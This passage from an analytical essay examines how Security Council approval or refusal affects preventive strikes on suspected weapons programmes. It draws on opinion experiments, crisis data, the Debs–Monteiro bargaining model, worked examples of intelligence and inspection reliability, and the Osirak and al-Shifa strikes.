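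Chu explains this by identity. People in liberal democracies want to know what countries like theirs think, and they fear differing from them. Japanese respondents reacted much as Americans did, although Japan is not in NATO. Egyptians responded to the Arab League and hardly at all to NATO or the Council. A survey of British members of parliament found that they preferred an intervention approved by NATO but not the Council to one approved by the Council but not NATO. If Chu is right, a Western government will lose little support at home over a Russian or Chinese veto as long as its allies agree with it, and it would lose more if those allies refused approval.

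Chu also cites an experiment in which governments gained support among foreign publics by seeking the Council's approval, even when opposition from some permanent members led to a refusal. Respondents seem to have given the government credit for asking and discounted the veto. An attacker facing a hostile permanent member can therefore ask, be refused and still have more foreign support than if it had never asked. This result does not fit a theory in which public support depends on legality.

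Chapman and Reiter found that only the Security Council's approval raised public support, whereas the experiments found that approval from NATO or the African Union could raise it as much or more. The historical study uses real crises but cannot isolate the effect of approval, which the experiments can do, though only for hypothetical wars. Averaging the results would therefore be wrong, but both kinds of study found that some outside endorsement raises support.

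The local population's consent may matter more to the public than a vote by an international body. *A Matter of Principle* (2026), an article summary from ELAC, an Oxford institute that studies the ethics and law of war, reports that Americans are significantly more willing to support an intervention if the local population consents to it, even when the mission is cheap and likely to succeed. A state that bombs another state's laboratory will seldom have that consent.

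### Opposition during a crisis

Public support matters to deterrence only if leaders change course when they lose it, as the British and French leaders did in the Suez crisis of 1956. After Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal, Britain and France went to the Security Council before attacking, partly to provide cover for a decision they had already made. They then vetoed the resolution against them, but the matter moved to the General Assembly, which called for a ceasefire by 64 votes to 5 on 2 November.

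*Institutional Opposition, Regime Accountability, and International Conflict* (Chiba and Fang, 2014) describes what followed in Britain. Crowds demonstrated in London, and the leader of the opposition asked the prime minister, Anthony Eden, whether the government would obey the Assembly. Eden's evasive reply caused such an uproar that the House of Commons met on a Saturday to continue the debate. Britain announced a ceasefire on 6 November. The UN debates had also exposed Eden's shifting explanations: first separating Egypt and Israel, then preventing a wider war, and finally self-defence.

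During the Suez crisis, the American government helped to start a run on the pound, and Britain could not easily pay for a war while its currency was collapsing. The UN General Assembly's vote made it easier for the United States to apply that pressure. No state could have put the same pressure on the United States, so Suez gives limited reason to hope that refusing approval would restrain a superpower.

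Boehmer, Gartzke and Nordstrom (2004) noted that recent statistical studies had found that international organisations reduced disputes, had no effect on them or increased them, depending on the researchers' assumptions. Much of this work counted the organisations that two states both belonged to, whereas Chiba and Fang examined what an organisation did during a crisis.

Chiba and Fang used data on territorial disputes between 1946 and 1995, and found 242 cases in which a state that claimed another's territory made a military threat. An international organisation opposed the claimant in 90 of them. In 177 of the 242 cases, the claimant escalated to a high level, either by building up its forces beyond the original threat or by using force on a large scale.

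Chiba and Fang estimate that a highly democratic claimant with a military advantage and valuable territory at stake has a 94% chance of high escalation without opposition and a 76% chance with it. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 4 to 31 percentage points. They found no effect distinguishable from zero for autocratic claimants. They attribute the difference to voters in a democracy, who can find out what an organisation has decided and remove a leader who ignores it.

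In that scenario, opposition would prevent about one escalation in five. That is a useful reduction, but three-quarters of democratic claimants would still escalate.

Even this estimate depends heavily on how Chiba and Fang handled a selection problem. Organisations tend to step in when a crisis is already getting worse, so their opposition can appear to cause the escalation that prompted it. When Chiba and Fang ignored this problem, the result changed sign, and the chance of high escalation was 99% with opposition and 93% without. To correct for it, they estimated opposition and escalation together, assuming that belonging to more security organisations made a claimant more likely to face opposition but did not otherwise affect escalation. Membership predicted opposition only weakly. Several variations of the model gave similar results, but the raw data alone would not support the finding.

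Chiba and Fang also checked whether American pressure explained their result. The United States had tried to dissuade the claimant in 17 of the 90 cases, and 16 of those escalated to a high level anyway. In another check, all eight cases involving sanctions, the threat of sanctions or similar coercive measures also escalated to a high level. Outside coercion is therefore unlikely to explain the result, though governments probably saved such measures for the worst crises.

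The study is about claims to land, and it counts an organisation as opposing the claimant even if that organisation told both sides to stop fighting. A government that fears a foreign weapons programme may be harder to dissuade than one that wants a strip of border territory, because it thinks its survival is at risk.

### How approval can embolden a state

If refusal adds to the burden of using force, approval reduces it. *International Organizations, Strategy, and Crisis Bargaining* (Chapman and Wolford 2010) considers how organisations affect bargaining between states in a crisis, where approval can embolden a state to demand more.

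Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and the stronger one has a 70% chance of winning all of it in a war. If the stronger state would suffer losses worth 30 by fighting without approval, war is worth 40 to it, and it will accept any settlement above that. If approval brings enough help to reduce those losses to 10, war is worth 60. An offer of 50 from the weaker state would therefore prevent war only if the stronger state lacked approval.

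The weaker state would usually prefer to raise its offer to just over 60, since a war would leave it with even less. War becomes likely if it underestimates how much approval has helped its opponent, or if it has nothing left to concede. For example, a government that other states wrongly suspect of having a secret weapons programme cannot hand over weapons that do not exist, and each new resolution reduces what its opponent would lose by attacking.

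The partners that approval attracts can have a similar effect. According to the Strauss Center's *Showing Restraint, Signaling Resolve* (2014), most people assume that allies soften a powerful state's threats by demanding limits on the operation in return for their help. Scott Wolford argues that partners can lower the chance of war but raise it when the target is weak. A target may conclude from a softened threat that nobody intends to carry it out.

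For preventive force, much therefore depends on whom the Council approves. A body that seldom approves unjustified strikes does little harm by making approved strikes politically easier. A coalition of friends that approves 80% of unjustified strikes, as the friend does in the illustration, could lead to more of them than if no one had sought approval.

### From public support to deterrence

The evidence is strongest for the first step, that approval increases public support. It is weaker on whether losing public support leads governments to withhold help, and weakest on whether an attacker that expects to lose help calls off its strike. Most of the evidence also compares approval with the absence of approval rather than with refusal. The Council has seldom voted on a request for permission to make a preventive strike, so researchers have almost no refusals to study.

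How much public opinion affects a government's decisions depends on the danger the government sees. A study summarised in the Peace Science Digest found that public opinion decided whether European Union members joined the 2011 intervention in Libya. In the coalition against the Islamic State, by contrast, governments saw a clear threat to their interests, which produced both the public support and the military action. A refusal by the Council is therefore more likely to keep states that don't feel threatened by a programme from joining a strike than to stop a state that does.

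The clearest case of a leader backing down over approval involves national legislatures rather than the Council. In 2013 Britain and the United States were preparing to strike Syria over its use of chemical weapons. David Cameron, the British prime minister, asked the House of Commons to support a strike and lost the vote. President Obama then asked Congress, but before it voted, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and the strike never happened. *War and Constitutional Design* (Ginsburg, 2014) concludes that asking reluctant legislatures made military action harder and contributed to both leaders backing down, though nobody knows whether Obama would have attacked without Congress. Both leaders answered to their legislatures in a way that no leader answers to the Council.

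Refusal can be useful without stopping every strike, since it may dissuade a government that is undecided. In the earlier illustration of penalties, an attacker that valued a strike at 100 went ahead once it put the chance of danger above 20%. If refusal also deprives it of help and support worth 20, that threshold rises to 40%. Like a fixed fine, however, refusal has the least effect on the state that fears the greatest catastrophe. For a state that values the strike at 1,000, the threshold rises only from 2% to 4%.

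The attacker's loss from a refusal depends on whose vote produces it, whereas the penalty that Buchanan and Keohane propose depends on whether the attacker turns out to be right. If a refusal means a loss of 20 and the sceptic's vote decides, the average added loss is 18 for an unjustified strike and 8 for a justified one. If the determined rival's veto decides, the averages are about 20 and 18, so the veto discourages justified strikes almost as much as unjustified ones. If outsiders discount the rival's veto, as the experiment that Chu cites suggests they do, it discourages neither very much.

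Governments seldom announce that they dropped a plan to strike because they expected a refusal, so the public record probably understates how often the prospect of refusal deters strikes. The record also contains many strikes that governments decided against for other reasons, and historians would need cabinet papers to tell the two kinds of case apart.

The effect of a refusal also depends on the kind of operation. In 1990 the United States needed Saudi bases and months of co-operation from dozens of governments, which gave those governments something to withhold. A single night's air raid from the attacker's own territory needs much less help, perhaps only permission to cross a neighbour's airspace. Secret sabotage needs even less, and the attacker can avoid the political consequences for as long as nobody can prove who did it.

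## How uncertain evidence leads to mistaken strikes

A state that strikes after being refused authorisation may face worse consequences, but the refusal gives it no information about what is inside the building it wants to bomb. The target state often wants to keep the contents secret. It may be hiding a weapons programme or the fact that it has none, and the two can look much the same from outside.

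### Why a state might strike without evidence

In many theories of preventive war, economic growth shifts the balance of power, and a declining state attacks a rising one while it still can. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a decision to build weapons. A rival may be able to deter that decision, whereas it cannot deter economic growth. Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, contrasts Japan and West Germany in the 1980s with Iran. Japan and West Germany grew quickly but chose not to arm heavily, and they never alarmed the United States. Iran was not gaining on the United States economically but could change its position completely by building a bomb.

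Debs and Monteiro model a target and a stronger state bargaining over something both want. The target may build a weapon, and the stronger state may attack before the weapon is ready.

1. The target decides in secret whether to build, at a cost *k*.
2. If the target builds, the stronger state finds clear evidence of it with probability *d*. If the target does not build, there is no evidence to find.
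3. The stronger state either attacks or offers the target a share of the prize. An attack always stops the weapon.
4. If there has been no attack, a target that built now has its weapon, and the two bargain again. An armed target would do better in a war, so it can demand a larger share.

Let *G* be the present value of that larger share. The stronger state loses whatever the target gains, so *G* is also the loss that an attack would prevent. Let *W* be the value that a war would waste. Building can be worthwhile only if *G* exceeds *k*, and attacking a known builder is worthwhile only if *G* exceeds *W*.

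In an online appendix to *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2016) define both quantities by what each side expects from a war, with the whole prize counted as 1. The target expects *a* if it is armed and *u* if it is unarmed, and the stronger state expects *v* from a war against an unarmed target. Then *G* = δ(*a* − *u*) and *W* = 1 − *u* − *v*, where the discount factor δ is the weight both sides give to the second round.

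When *G* is below *k*, the target has no reason to build. When *G* is above *k* but below *W*, the target builds and the stronger state tolerates it. War is possible only when *G* exceeds both *k* and *W* and the programme can be hidden. If the stronger state always detects a programme (*d* = 1), a target that builds spends *k* and then loses the weapon to an attack, so it does not build, and the stronger state, knowing this, does not attack. If detection is imperfect, a target that expects to be attacked only if it is caught gains (1 − *d*)*G* on average from building. It is still deterred if this gain is no more than *k*, that is, if *d* is at least 1 − *k*/*G*.

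Below that level of detection, neither side has a safe policy. If the stronger state attacked only on clear evidence, every target would build and hope to escape notice. If every target built, the stronger state would attack them all, with or without evidence. But then building would never pay, no target would build, and the attacks would be pointless. The only stable outcome is for each side to be unpredictable. After finding nothing, the stronger state puts the chance of a hidden programme at *q*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *qd*), where *q* is the probability that the target builds. It is indifferent between attacking and waiting when that chance multiplied by *G* equals *W*, which gives

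*q* = 1 / (*d* + (1 − *d*)*G*/*W*).

The target is indifferent about building when the stronger state, having found nothing, holds off with probability

*r* = *k* / ((1 − *d*)*G*).

Because *r* is less than 1, the stronger state sometimes attacks targets it has found no evidence against, and some of those targets have built nothing.

The third result is that when strikes set the target back for longer, there are fewer attacks, but a larger share of them hit innocent states. In a longer version of the game, an attack prevents the target from building for *N* rounds. A larger *N* gives the stronger state more rounds of safety from one war, so attacking becomes more attractive. Fewer targets then dare to build, so *q* falls. But *r* does not depend on *N*, so the stronger state attacks without evidence as often as before.

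An example shows how large these effects can be, using illustrative numbers that are not Debs and Monteiro's. Suppose that *G* is 60, *W* is 20 and *k* is 6, and that the stronger state detects half of all real programmes. In 100 such crises, 50 targets build. The stronger state catches 25 of them and attacks. It finds nothing on the other 75 targets but attacks 60 of them anyway, of which 20 are hidden builders and 40 have built nothing. Of its 85 strikes, 40 are mistaken. The table shows what happens when the loss from war or the rate of detection changes. A smaller loss from war has the same effect here as a longer-lasting strike has in the longer game.

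| Loss from war (*W*) | Programmes detected | Targets that build, per 100 | Strikes per 100 | Mistaken strikes per 100 | Share mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 50 | 85 | 40 | 47% |
| 12 | 50% | 33 | 83 | 53 | 64% |
| 30 | 50% | 67 | 87 | 27 | 31% |
| 20 | 80% | 71 | 79 | 14 | 18% |
| 20 | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

If striking without approval increased the attacker's losses enough to raise *W* from 20 to 30, 13 fewer innocent states in every 100 would be hit, but the share of targets building weapons would rise from half to two-thirds. Better detection has a larger effect. At a detection rate of 80%, mistaken strikes fall by almost two-thirds, although more targets build because the stronger state is less quick to attack without evidence. At 90%, targets no longer gain from building, so both the programmes and the strikes stop. On these numbers, an inspectorate that could find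 nine programmes in ten would be more useful than any penalty for striking without permission.

The stronger state might also pay the target not to build. Debs and Monteiro find that in the longer game this bargain can fail, even between states that care a great deal about the future. The payment has to be large enough to make secret building unattractive, but a larger payment also makes the stronger state more tempted to attack and get the same result without paying.

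*When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020) gives another reason why being good at strikes can backfire. In its model, the stronger state can see what the target is building, but the target does not know how much it can build before the stronger state responds. A target that expects a short raid rather than a war may take more risks. Schram's example is Operation Desert Fox, four days of American bombing in 1998 after Iraq had turned away weapons inspectors. If Saddam Hussein expected the next response to be similar, the success of the raid may have encouraged the defiance that led to the 2003 invasion. Schram presents this conjecture about Saddam's thinking as a possibility.

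Debs and Monteiro use the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example, but it fits their model less well than it seems to. In a comment quoted under Kocher's post, the political scientist David Lake asks where the uncertainty was, since everyone in the Bush administration was "absolutely convinced" that Iraq was developing such weapons. If Lake is right, the model explains why a government that knows it may be wrong might still attack, but not how a government could be certain and mistaken, because in the model evidence of a programme appears only if the programme is real.

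### What an inspection adds

Real intelligence produces false alarms, and when most suspected programmes are harmless, most alarms can be false. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that 100 of 1,000 suspicious programmes are making weapons, and that intelligence flags 90% of those and 20% of the harmless ones. That produces 90 correct flags and 180 false ones, so a flagged programme has only a one-in-three chance of making weapons. An analyst who remembers that intelligence catches 90% of weapons programmes but forgets how many suspicious programmes are harmless may well feel as sure as Lake says the Bush administration did.

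Now suppose inspectors visit all 270 flagged programmes and reach the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the programme is real.

| Flagged programmes | Inspectors find weapons work | Inspectors find none |
|---|---|---|
| 90 real | 81 | 9 |
| 180 harmless | 18 | 162 |
| Chance that the programme is real | 82% | 5% |

A government that attacked every flagged programme would make 180 mistaken strikes. If it attacked only those where inspectors had found weapons work, it would make 18, and would miss nine real programmes that it would otherwise have hit. (Another ten real programmes never raised a flag, so neither policy touches them.)

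This works only if the inspectors gather their own evidence. If they visit no sites and rely on the same defector whose story prompted the suspicion, their report will agree with the intelligence whether or not the programme is real, so the chance that it is real stays at one in three. But if three governments pass on the defector's story and a council mistakes them for three independent sources, it will put the chance at 91%. A body that wants to weigh evidence properly therefore has to ask where each report came from, which intelligence services are especially reluctant to reveal.

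Inspectors also need access. If they can visit only the sites that a government has declared, they may miss half of the real programmes, and a clean report then lowers the chance that a programme exists only from 33% to about 22%. After Iraq's nuclear weapons programme was discovered in the 1990s, governments drew up the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA wider access to nuclear information and locations. According to Carlson (2026), it is now the standard for safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Saudi Arabia has long refused to accept it. A clean report is weaker evidence if the country has refused the protocol, even though it might be worded the same as a report on a country that has accepted it.

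Even a good inspection will not satisfy every government. In the example, 9 of the 171 programmes that inspectors clear (5%) are real weapons programmes. By the threshold *C*/(*C* + *H*), a state would still strike a cleared programme if it thought the harm from a real weapon was more than eighteen times the harm of a mistaken strike. Such a state would hold back only if the inspection were much more accurate than 90%.

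### Who has to prove what

Someone has to decide how much certainty a strike requires, and who loses if the evidence falls short. Matthew Waxman, a law professor who had worked at the American State and Defense Departments, addressed this problem six years after the invasion of Iraq in *The Use of Force Against States that Might Have Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Waxman 2009). He starts from the premise that intelligence about such weapons is and will remain limited. The law therefore has to work for cases in which well-informed people disagree and further investigation won't settle the matter.

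Waxman defends a position he calls "reasonable necessity", which lies between the strict reading of the Charter, which he calls the "traditional view", and the "unilateralist" claim to a broader right of self-defence. It would let a state use force without the Council's authorisation in a narrow set of cases, if force was reasonably necessary by an objective standard. The government's sincere belief that force was necessary would not be enough.

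Council members also have to choose what level of certainty to require, and the strict reading of the Charter does not supply one. Waxman tells readers who reject his exception that questions of evidence matter just as much when the Council decides. He also thinks the two approaches can strengthen each other. If the Council regularly stated what evidence it expected in a case for force, a government that later acted alone would find it harder to claim that its own evidence had been reasonable.

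In a later article, quoted in *Jus ad Bellum's Regulatory Form*, Waxman described the wider dispute as one between "clear and rigid rules" and "flexible standards". Corten (2013) objected that lawyers who read the Charter narrowly also accept grey zones and some balancing in each case, but that most of them think the existing rules permit less. That seems right, and it narrows the disagreement to what a state may do while the evidence remains doubtful, since both sides need a way to judge such evidence.

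The strict reading puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to strike. That state has to persuade the Council, and if enough members remain unsure, force stays unlawful. Under Waxman's exception, the attacker would still have to show that its judgement was reasonable, but it would not have to persuade anyone before it acted. He argues that rules of evidence reflect choices about which risks to run. The International Court of Justice has not settled what proof is required. Green's *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice* examines how the Court's requirements have shifted in self-defence cases.

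The hardest cases are those in which the target hides or bluffs. A government without the suspected weapon may obstruct inspectors because it has other things to hide, and its obstruction can be mistaken for an admission. Schram cites research suggesting that Saddam kept inspectors out because they would have recorded how many weapons he had and where they were, and his enemies could have used the information. A weak state without a weapon may also want a dangerous neighbour to believe it has one.

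Obstructing inspectors is weaker evidence of guilt when innocent states often do it too. If they did it as often as guilty states, it would be no evidence of guilt. Suppose that 90% of states with a real programme would turn inspectors away, and 30% of states without one would too. If the chance of a real programme was 10% beforehand, obstruction raises it to 25%. That justifies more pressure and a closer look, but the state is still three times as likely to be innocent as guilty.

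Putting the whole burden of proof on the target creates a different problem, because the target would have to prove a negative. A government that destroyed its weapons in secret and kept no records cannot do that, even if it wants to. Dividing the burden is more sensible. The target would have to answer specific questions and admit inspectors to specific places, and would face sanctions or wider inspections if it refused. The state asking for force would still have to show that a programme probably existed. The target's share could reasonably be heavier if it already had a duty to disarm, as Iraq did after 1991, since it would then have to account for weapons it was known to have had.

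This would also give innocent targets a reason to co-operate that they lack in Debs and Monteiro's model. There, the stronger state demands so much that an unarmed target does no better in peace than in war, so it gains nothing by proving its innocence. Real governments have much to lose from an air raid, so they are more likely to let inspectors in if they believe a clean report will protect them.

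Even a body that applied these rules well would seldom see conclusive proof. *Iran, Military Strikes, and the Limits of WMD Intelligence* (Waxman, 2012) contrasts two American presentations to the Security Council. In 1962 Adlai Stevenson showed photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba that nobody could plausibly dispute. In 2003 Colin Powell presented circumstantial evidence that suggested, but did not prove, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Waxman expects future cases to look more like Powell's, and thinks that neither the intelligence reforms after Iraq nor a change of president removed all the causes of the failure there.

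### Secret evidence and agencies that can keep it

Stevenson's photographs persuaded people because anyone could look at them. But in March 1963 the director of the CIA wrote that publicity about the missile crisis had damaged America's ability to collect intelligence. According to another American memorandum from that month, the Soviets would now know "exactly what mistakes to avoid". The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson quote both documents in their work on why governments keep quiet about violations they discover.

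*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) argues that states often want to expose a rival's secret programme but fear revealing how they found it. If a state publishes a telephone intercept, the target will know to change its telephones, and publishing a detail that only one official knew can get that official killed. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries act against Pakistan, but they withheld what they knew.

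A government can protect an intelligence source by publishing only its conclusion, but Carnegie and Carson explain in a draft chapter of *Secrets in Global Governance* why this usually fails to persuade. The details a government removes are often the ones that would let others check the claim. Without them, listeners have only the word of a state with an interest in the outcome, and sensible listeners will suspect manipulation. Sharing the full evidence with a few close allies protects the source but persuades too few governments. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a nuclear site, but the votes it needs on the IAEA's Board belong to countries such as Ghana and Estonia.

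Byman (2025) finds that the American system for releasing intelligence often defaults to a ban on sharing with foreigners, even when the information would not expose an especially sensitive source. Some partners also fear that the United States will use the intelligence it does share to manipulate their decisions, which is understandable after the claims about Iraq.

An international agency can help if governments trust it to keep a secret. Carnegie and Carson compare such an agency to a bank vault. A state gives its intelligence to a small number of officials, who store it securely and limit who can see it. The agency's experts then compare it with satellite images and other states' reports, and the agency can send inspectors if it has them. It then publishes its conclusion and whatever its inspectors found by following up the intelligence, but not the intelligence itself.

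The agency needs a reputation for discretion and for independence, which it earns partly by rejecting bad information. It does not need to be perfectly secure. An official at one international organisation told Carnegie and Carson that its members expected a few states known for cyber-espionage to get into some of its systems. The members kept submitting secrets because the system still hid them from almost everyone else. Leaks of sensitive information were rare across the organisations Carnegie and Carson studied.

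Carnegie and Carson's main evidence on nuclear weapons comes from the IAEA, which became better at protecting intelligence after the Cold War. *Nuclear Proliferation* (2020) uses new data on intelligence disclosures to the agency and covers every known case of nuclear proliferation. It finds that after this protection improved, states shared more intelligence with the agency and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

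The first finding follows closely from their theory and is the more convincing. The second has more competing explanations. The Cold War ended and the Additional Protocol was introduced in the same years, and either could have reduced the number of suspected sites even if the agency had not changed how it handled secrets. A fall in *suspected* facilities could also mean that some governments had learned to hide them better. Debs and Monteiro's model also does not predict that every improvement in detection will reduce the number of programmes. In the model, the number falls only once detection is good enough to deter building. Below that level, better detection leads more targets to build, because the stronger state attacks less often without evidence.

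Even if an agency protects secrets better, governments will not share everything with it. Carnegie and Carson expect states to report on their rivals and keep quiet about their friends, and nobody can tell what a government has withheld. An agency that depends on tips will therefore look hardest at countries with powerful enemies. It should not treat a lack of tips about an ally of the United States or Russia as a sign of innocence. Governments could avoid this bias by giving the agency its own spies, but few would accept an international body that might spy on them.

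The Security Council would be a poor place to keep secret evidence. Its fifteen members include rivals of any state likely to bring evidence, and most diplomats in New York assume that foreign intelligence services intercept their communications. A smaller technical agency is better suited to keeping the evidence, with the Council voting on the agency's findings. Council members would then have to trust a conclusion without seeing all the evidence behind it. They have more reason to do so when inspectors have visited the site than when the agency has only vetted a file, because the file may contain nothing except the accuser's original claim.

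### Time, a known standard and the question of intent

Inspections take time, so a body that can make a would-be attacker wait may prevent a mistaken strike just by letting the inspectors finish. If a flagged programme has a one-in-three chance of being real and inspectors need a year to be certain, waiting is better unless a later strike would do more than three times as much harm as a strike now.

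An authorising body can also state in advance how much evidence it will require. It might require that a programme be more likely than not to be making weapons, say how much weight it gives to obstruction, and refuse to count repeated reports from one source as separate evidence. In the inspection example, a flag alone would not meet that standard, because the probability of weapons work is only 33%, but a flag confirmed by inspectors would, because the probability rises to 82%. States would still argue about the numbers, but a government that knew the standard would have a reason to look for the missing evidence before asking for permission to strike, and a suspected state would know what it had to show.

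None of this shows why the target's rulers want a weapon. Waxman states that possessing or pursuing weapons of mass destruction does not by itself justify self-defence, and that intent is a separate question. A government may want a nuclear weapon to use it, to deter an invasion, or to protect itself while it sponsors attacks by others. A Carnegie Endowment report on the case for the Iraq war says that intelligence services find capabilities easier to assess than intent. It also notes that the main target of Iraq's weapons was Iran, which is hard to reconcile with the American government's warnings that Saddam might give them to terrorists.

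If half of the states that build a weapon want it only for deterrence, a programme that is 82% likely to be real is 41% likely to be meant for more than deterrence. An inspection that proved the programme was real would raise that only to 50%. Debs and Monteiro's model does not depend on the target's intentions. In it, the stronger state attacks to protect its bargaining position, even if it knows that the target would never fire the weapon. A council with complete knowledge of such a programme would still have to decide whether a stronger rival's loss of influence justifies bombing it. To judge whether the target meant to attack, council members would have to rely on its threats, past wars and record of keeping treaties. This evidence is mostly public already, and governments can interpret it very differently even when they agree on every fact in an inspector's report.

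## Strikes on weapons programmes from 1981 to 2007 and the Council's response

Inspectors and an agreed standard of proof can restrain a government only if it submits its case before it attacks. Between 1981 and 2007, Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq and Syria. In the same period, the United States bombed a factory in Sudan and invaded Iraq with Britain and a few other allies. In all four cases the attacker feared what the target might produce. The attackers asked the Security Council for authorisation only before the invasion of Iraq.

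### Osirak, 1981

Iraq first asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, which would have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, but in 1975 agreed to supply a research reactor much less suited to making plutonium. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* reports that Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, publicly called the purchase a first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

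Israeli aircraft destroyed the Iraqi reactor on 7 June 1981, before it began operating. They killed at least ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (2021). Two days later the Israeli government, in its *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981), cited sources it called reliable "beyond any doubt" and claimed that Iraq had designed the reactor to make atomic bombs for use against Israel.

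Much depended on how fast the reactor could make plutonium, and the estimates that Reiter collects differ by a factor of eight. The most advanced bomb designs need about 5 kg of plutonium and simpler ones need more, so the times in the table are minimums. They are also based on the assumption that nobody noticed what Iraq was doing.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
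|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq's own scientists | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7–8 months |

Reiter thinks Iraq could hardly have kept such work secret. Its scientists would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times to make enough plutonium for one bomb. French technicians worked at the site and filed daily reports, and France would have noticed the extra demand for fuel. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, objected that Iraq could keep inspectors out, as it had for a few months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid. But some French technicians stayed during those months, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

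Later evidence mostly supports Reiter about the reactor. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a brief by the Norwegian scholar Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, concludes that Iraq wanted to use Osirak to train its scientists in skills they would need if Iraq later acquired an uninspected reactor. Evidence of an organised weapons programme before the raid is weaker. The claim that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979 comes from the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whom several colleagues accuse of exaggerating. The raid was therefore mistaken in the narrow sense that Iraq did not plan to make bomb material in that reactor, but Israel had good grounds to worry about Saddam's long-term aims.

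Israel did not put its evidence to the Council before the raid, but it warned the United States. In July 1980 Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, asked the Carter administration to stop shipments of enriched uranium to Iraq. Samuel Lewis, the American ambassador, told Washington to expect an Israeli attack, possibly within six months. The Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak* reports that the incoming Reagan administration lost or dismissed these warnings, and that Begin probably took its silence as consent. The new administration never tried to dissuade Israel, though the United States, as Israel's most important ally, might have succeeded.

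After the raid, Iraq's foreign minister, Saadoun Hammadi, demanded mandatory sanctions, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US, Iraq agree on A-raid resolve* (1981). On 12 June, Reagan approved a strategy to criticise Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment", according to a memorandum in *The Osirak Air Raid* (University of Maryland Digital Archive). Hammadi and Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador to the UN, then spent two days negotiating a text that Iraq could accept and the United States would not have to veto, as JTA's *U.S. Insists Vote in Council Condemned Raid, Not Israel* reported.

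All fifteen members of the UN Security Council voted for *Resolution 487 (1981)* on 19 June. They strongly condemned Israel's raid on Iraq's nuclear reactor as a "clear violation" of the Charter and called on Israel not to repeat it. They also held that Iraq was entitled to "appropriate redress", and urged Israel to place its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. The resolution contains no finding under Article 39, no reference to Chapter VII and no sanctions. Members had removed every penalty from the text because the United States might have vetoed it.

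The raid had few consequences for Israel, and Iraq never received any redress. The United States suspended deliveries of fighter aircraft on 10 June, and by August the freeze covered sixteen planes and was also a response to an Israeli air raid on Beirut. Secretary of State Alexander Haig then released all sixteen. According to *Reagan allows delivery of fighters to Israel*, he explained that the administration had not needed to make a legal judgement on the raids. The IAEA's members suspended technical assistance to Israel in September, according to Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981*. A year later they rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials, and the American delegation walked out. The United States did not resume full participation until February 1983, according to the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*.

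The United States, rather than Israel, suffered some of the political damage from the attack, because many Arabs assumed that the Americans had helped. An American intelligence assessment in July 1981 concluded that the attack had "hurt US interests". A powerful ally that shields an attacker from the Council can therefore suffer politically for the attack, which gives it a reason to discourage another.

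Researchers still disagree about whether the raid on Osirak delayed an Iraqi bomb. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) uses new Iraqi sources to argue that it triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed, though it also forced Iraq onto a slower, more difficult technical route. A decade later, Iraq was close to being able to make a nuclear weapon. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterwards. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the destruction of Osirak while it continued its work elsewhere.

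Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's defence of the raid on Osirak the best available. Tamsett argues that the raid worked, since Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. But he assumes that Osirak could have made 25 kg of plutonium a year, three times even the Israeli estimate. Reiter also points out that Iraqi scientists had not solved several problems of bomb design by 1991, so Iraq would probably have had no weapon by then even without the raid. In *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), the CIA judged that the raid had been a significant setback but had probably not changed Iraq's long-term ambitions, which fits Braut-Hegghammer's account fairly well.

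The IAEA's clean report on Osirak was probably right, but after 1981 the agency missed a much larger secret Iraqi programme for most of a decade. A council that relied on the agency would have been right to reject the raid, but later clean reports could have misled it into thinking Iraq was harmless.

### Al-Shifa, 1998

On 20 August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. Thirteen days earlier al-Qaeda had bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing more than 200 people. American officials claimed that the factory had links to al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, and to the production of the nerve agent VX. Their main physical evidence was a soil sample that an agent had secretly collected near the plant. It contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make VX.

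One sample is weak evidence because the laboratory could have made a mistake, the agent could have collected the soil somewhere else, or the chemical could have come from another site. Inspectors could have settled most of these doubts by collecting new samples openly and sending them to several laboratories.

On the day of the strike, the United States reported it to the Security Council as self-defence under Article 51. Sudan asked the Council to send a team to examine the ruins, and Arab and African governments supported the request. The United States saw no need for an inquiry, and the Council never sent a team. The invitation should have counted at least slightly in Sudan's favour.

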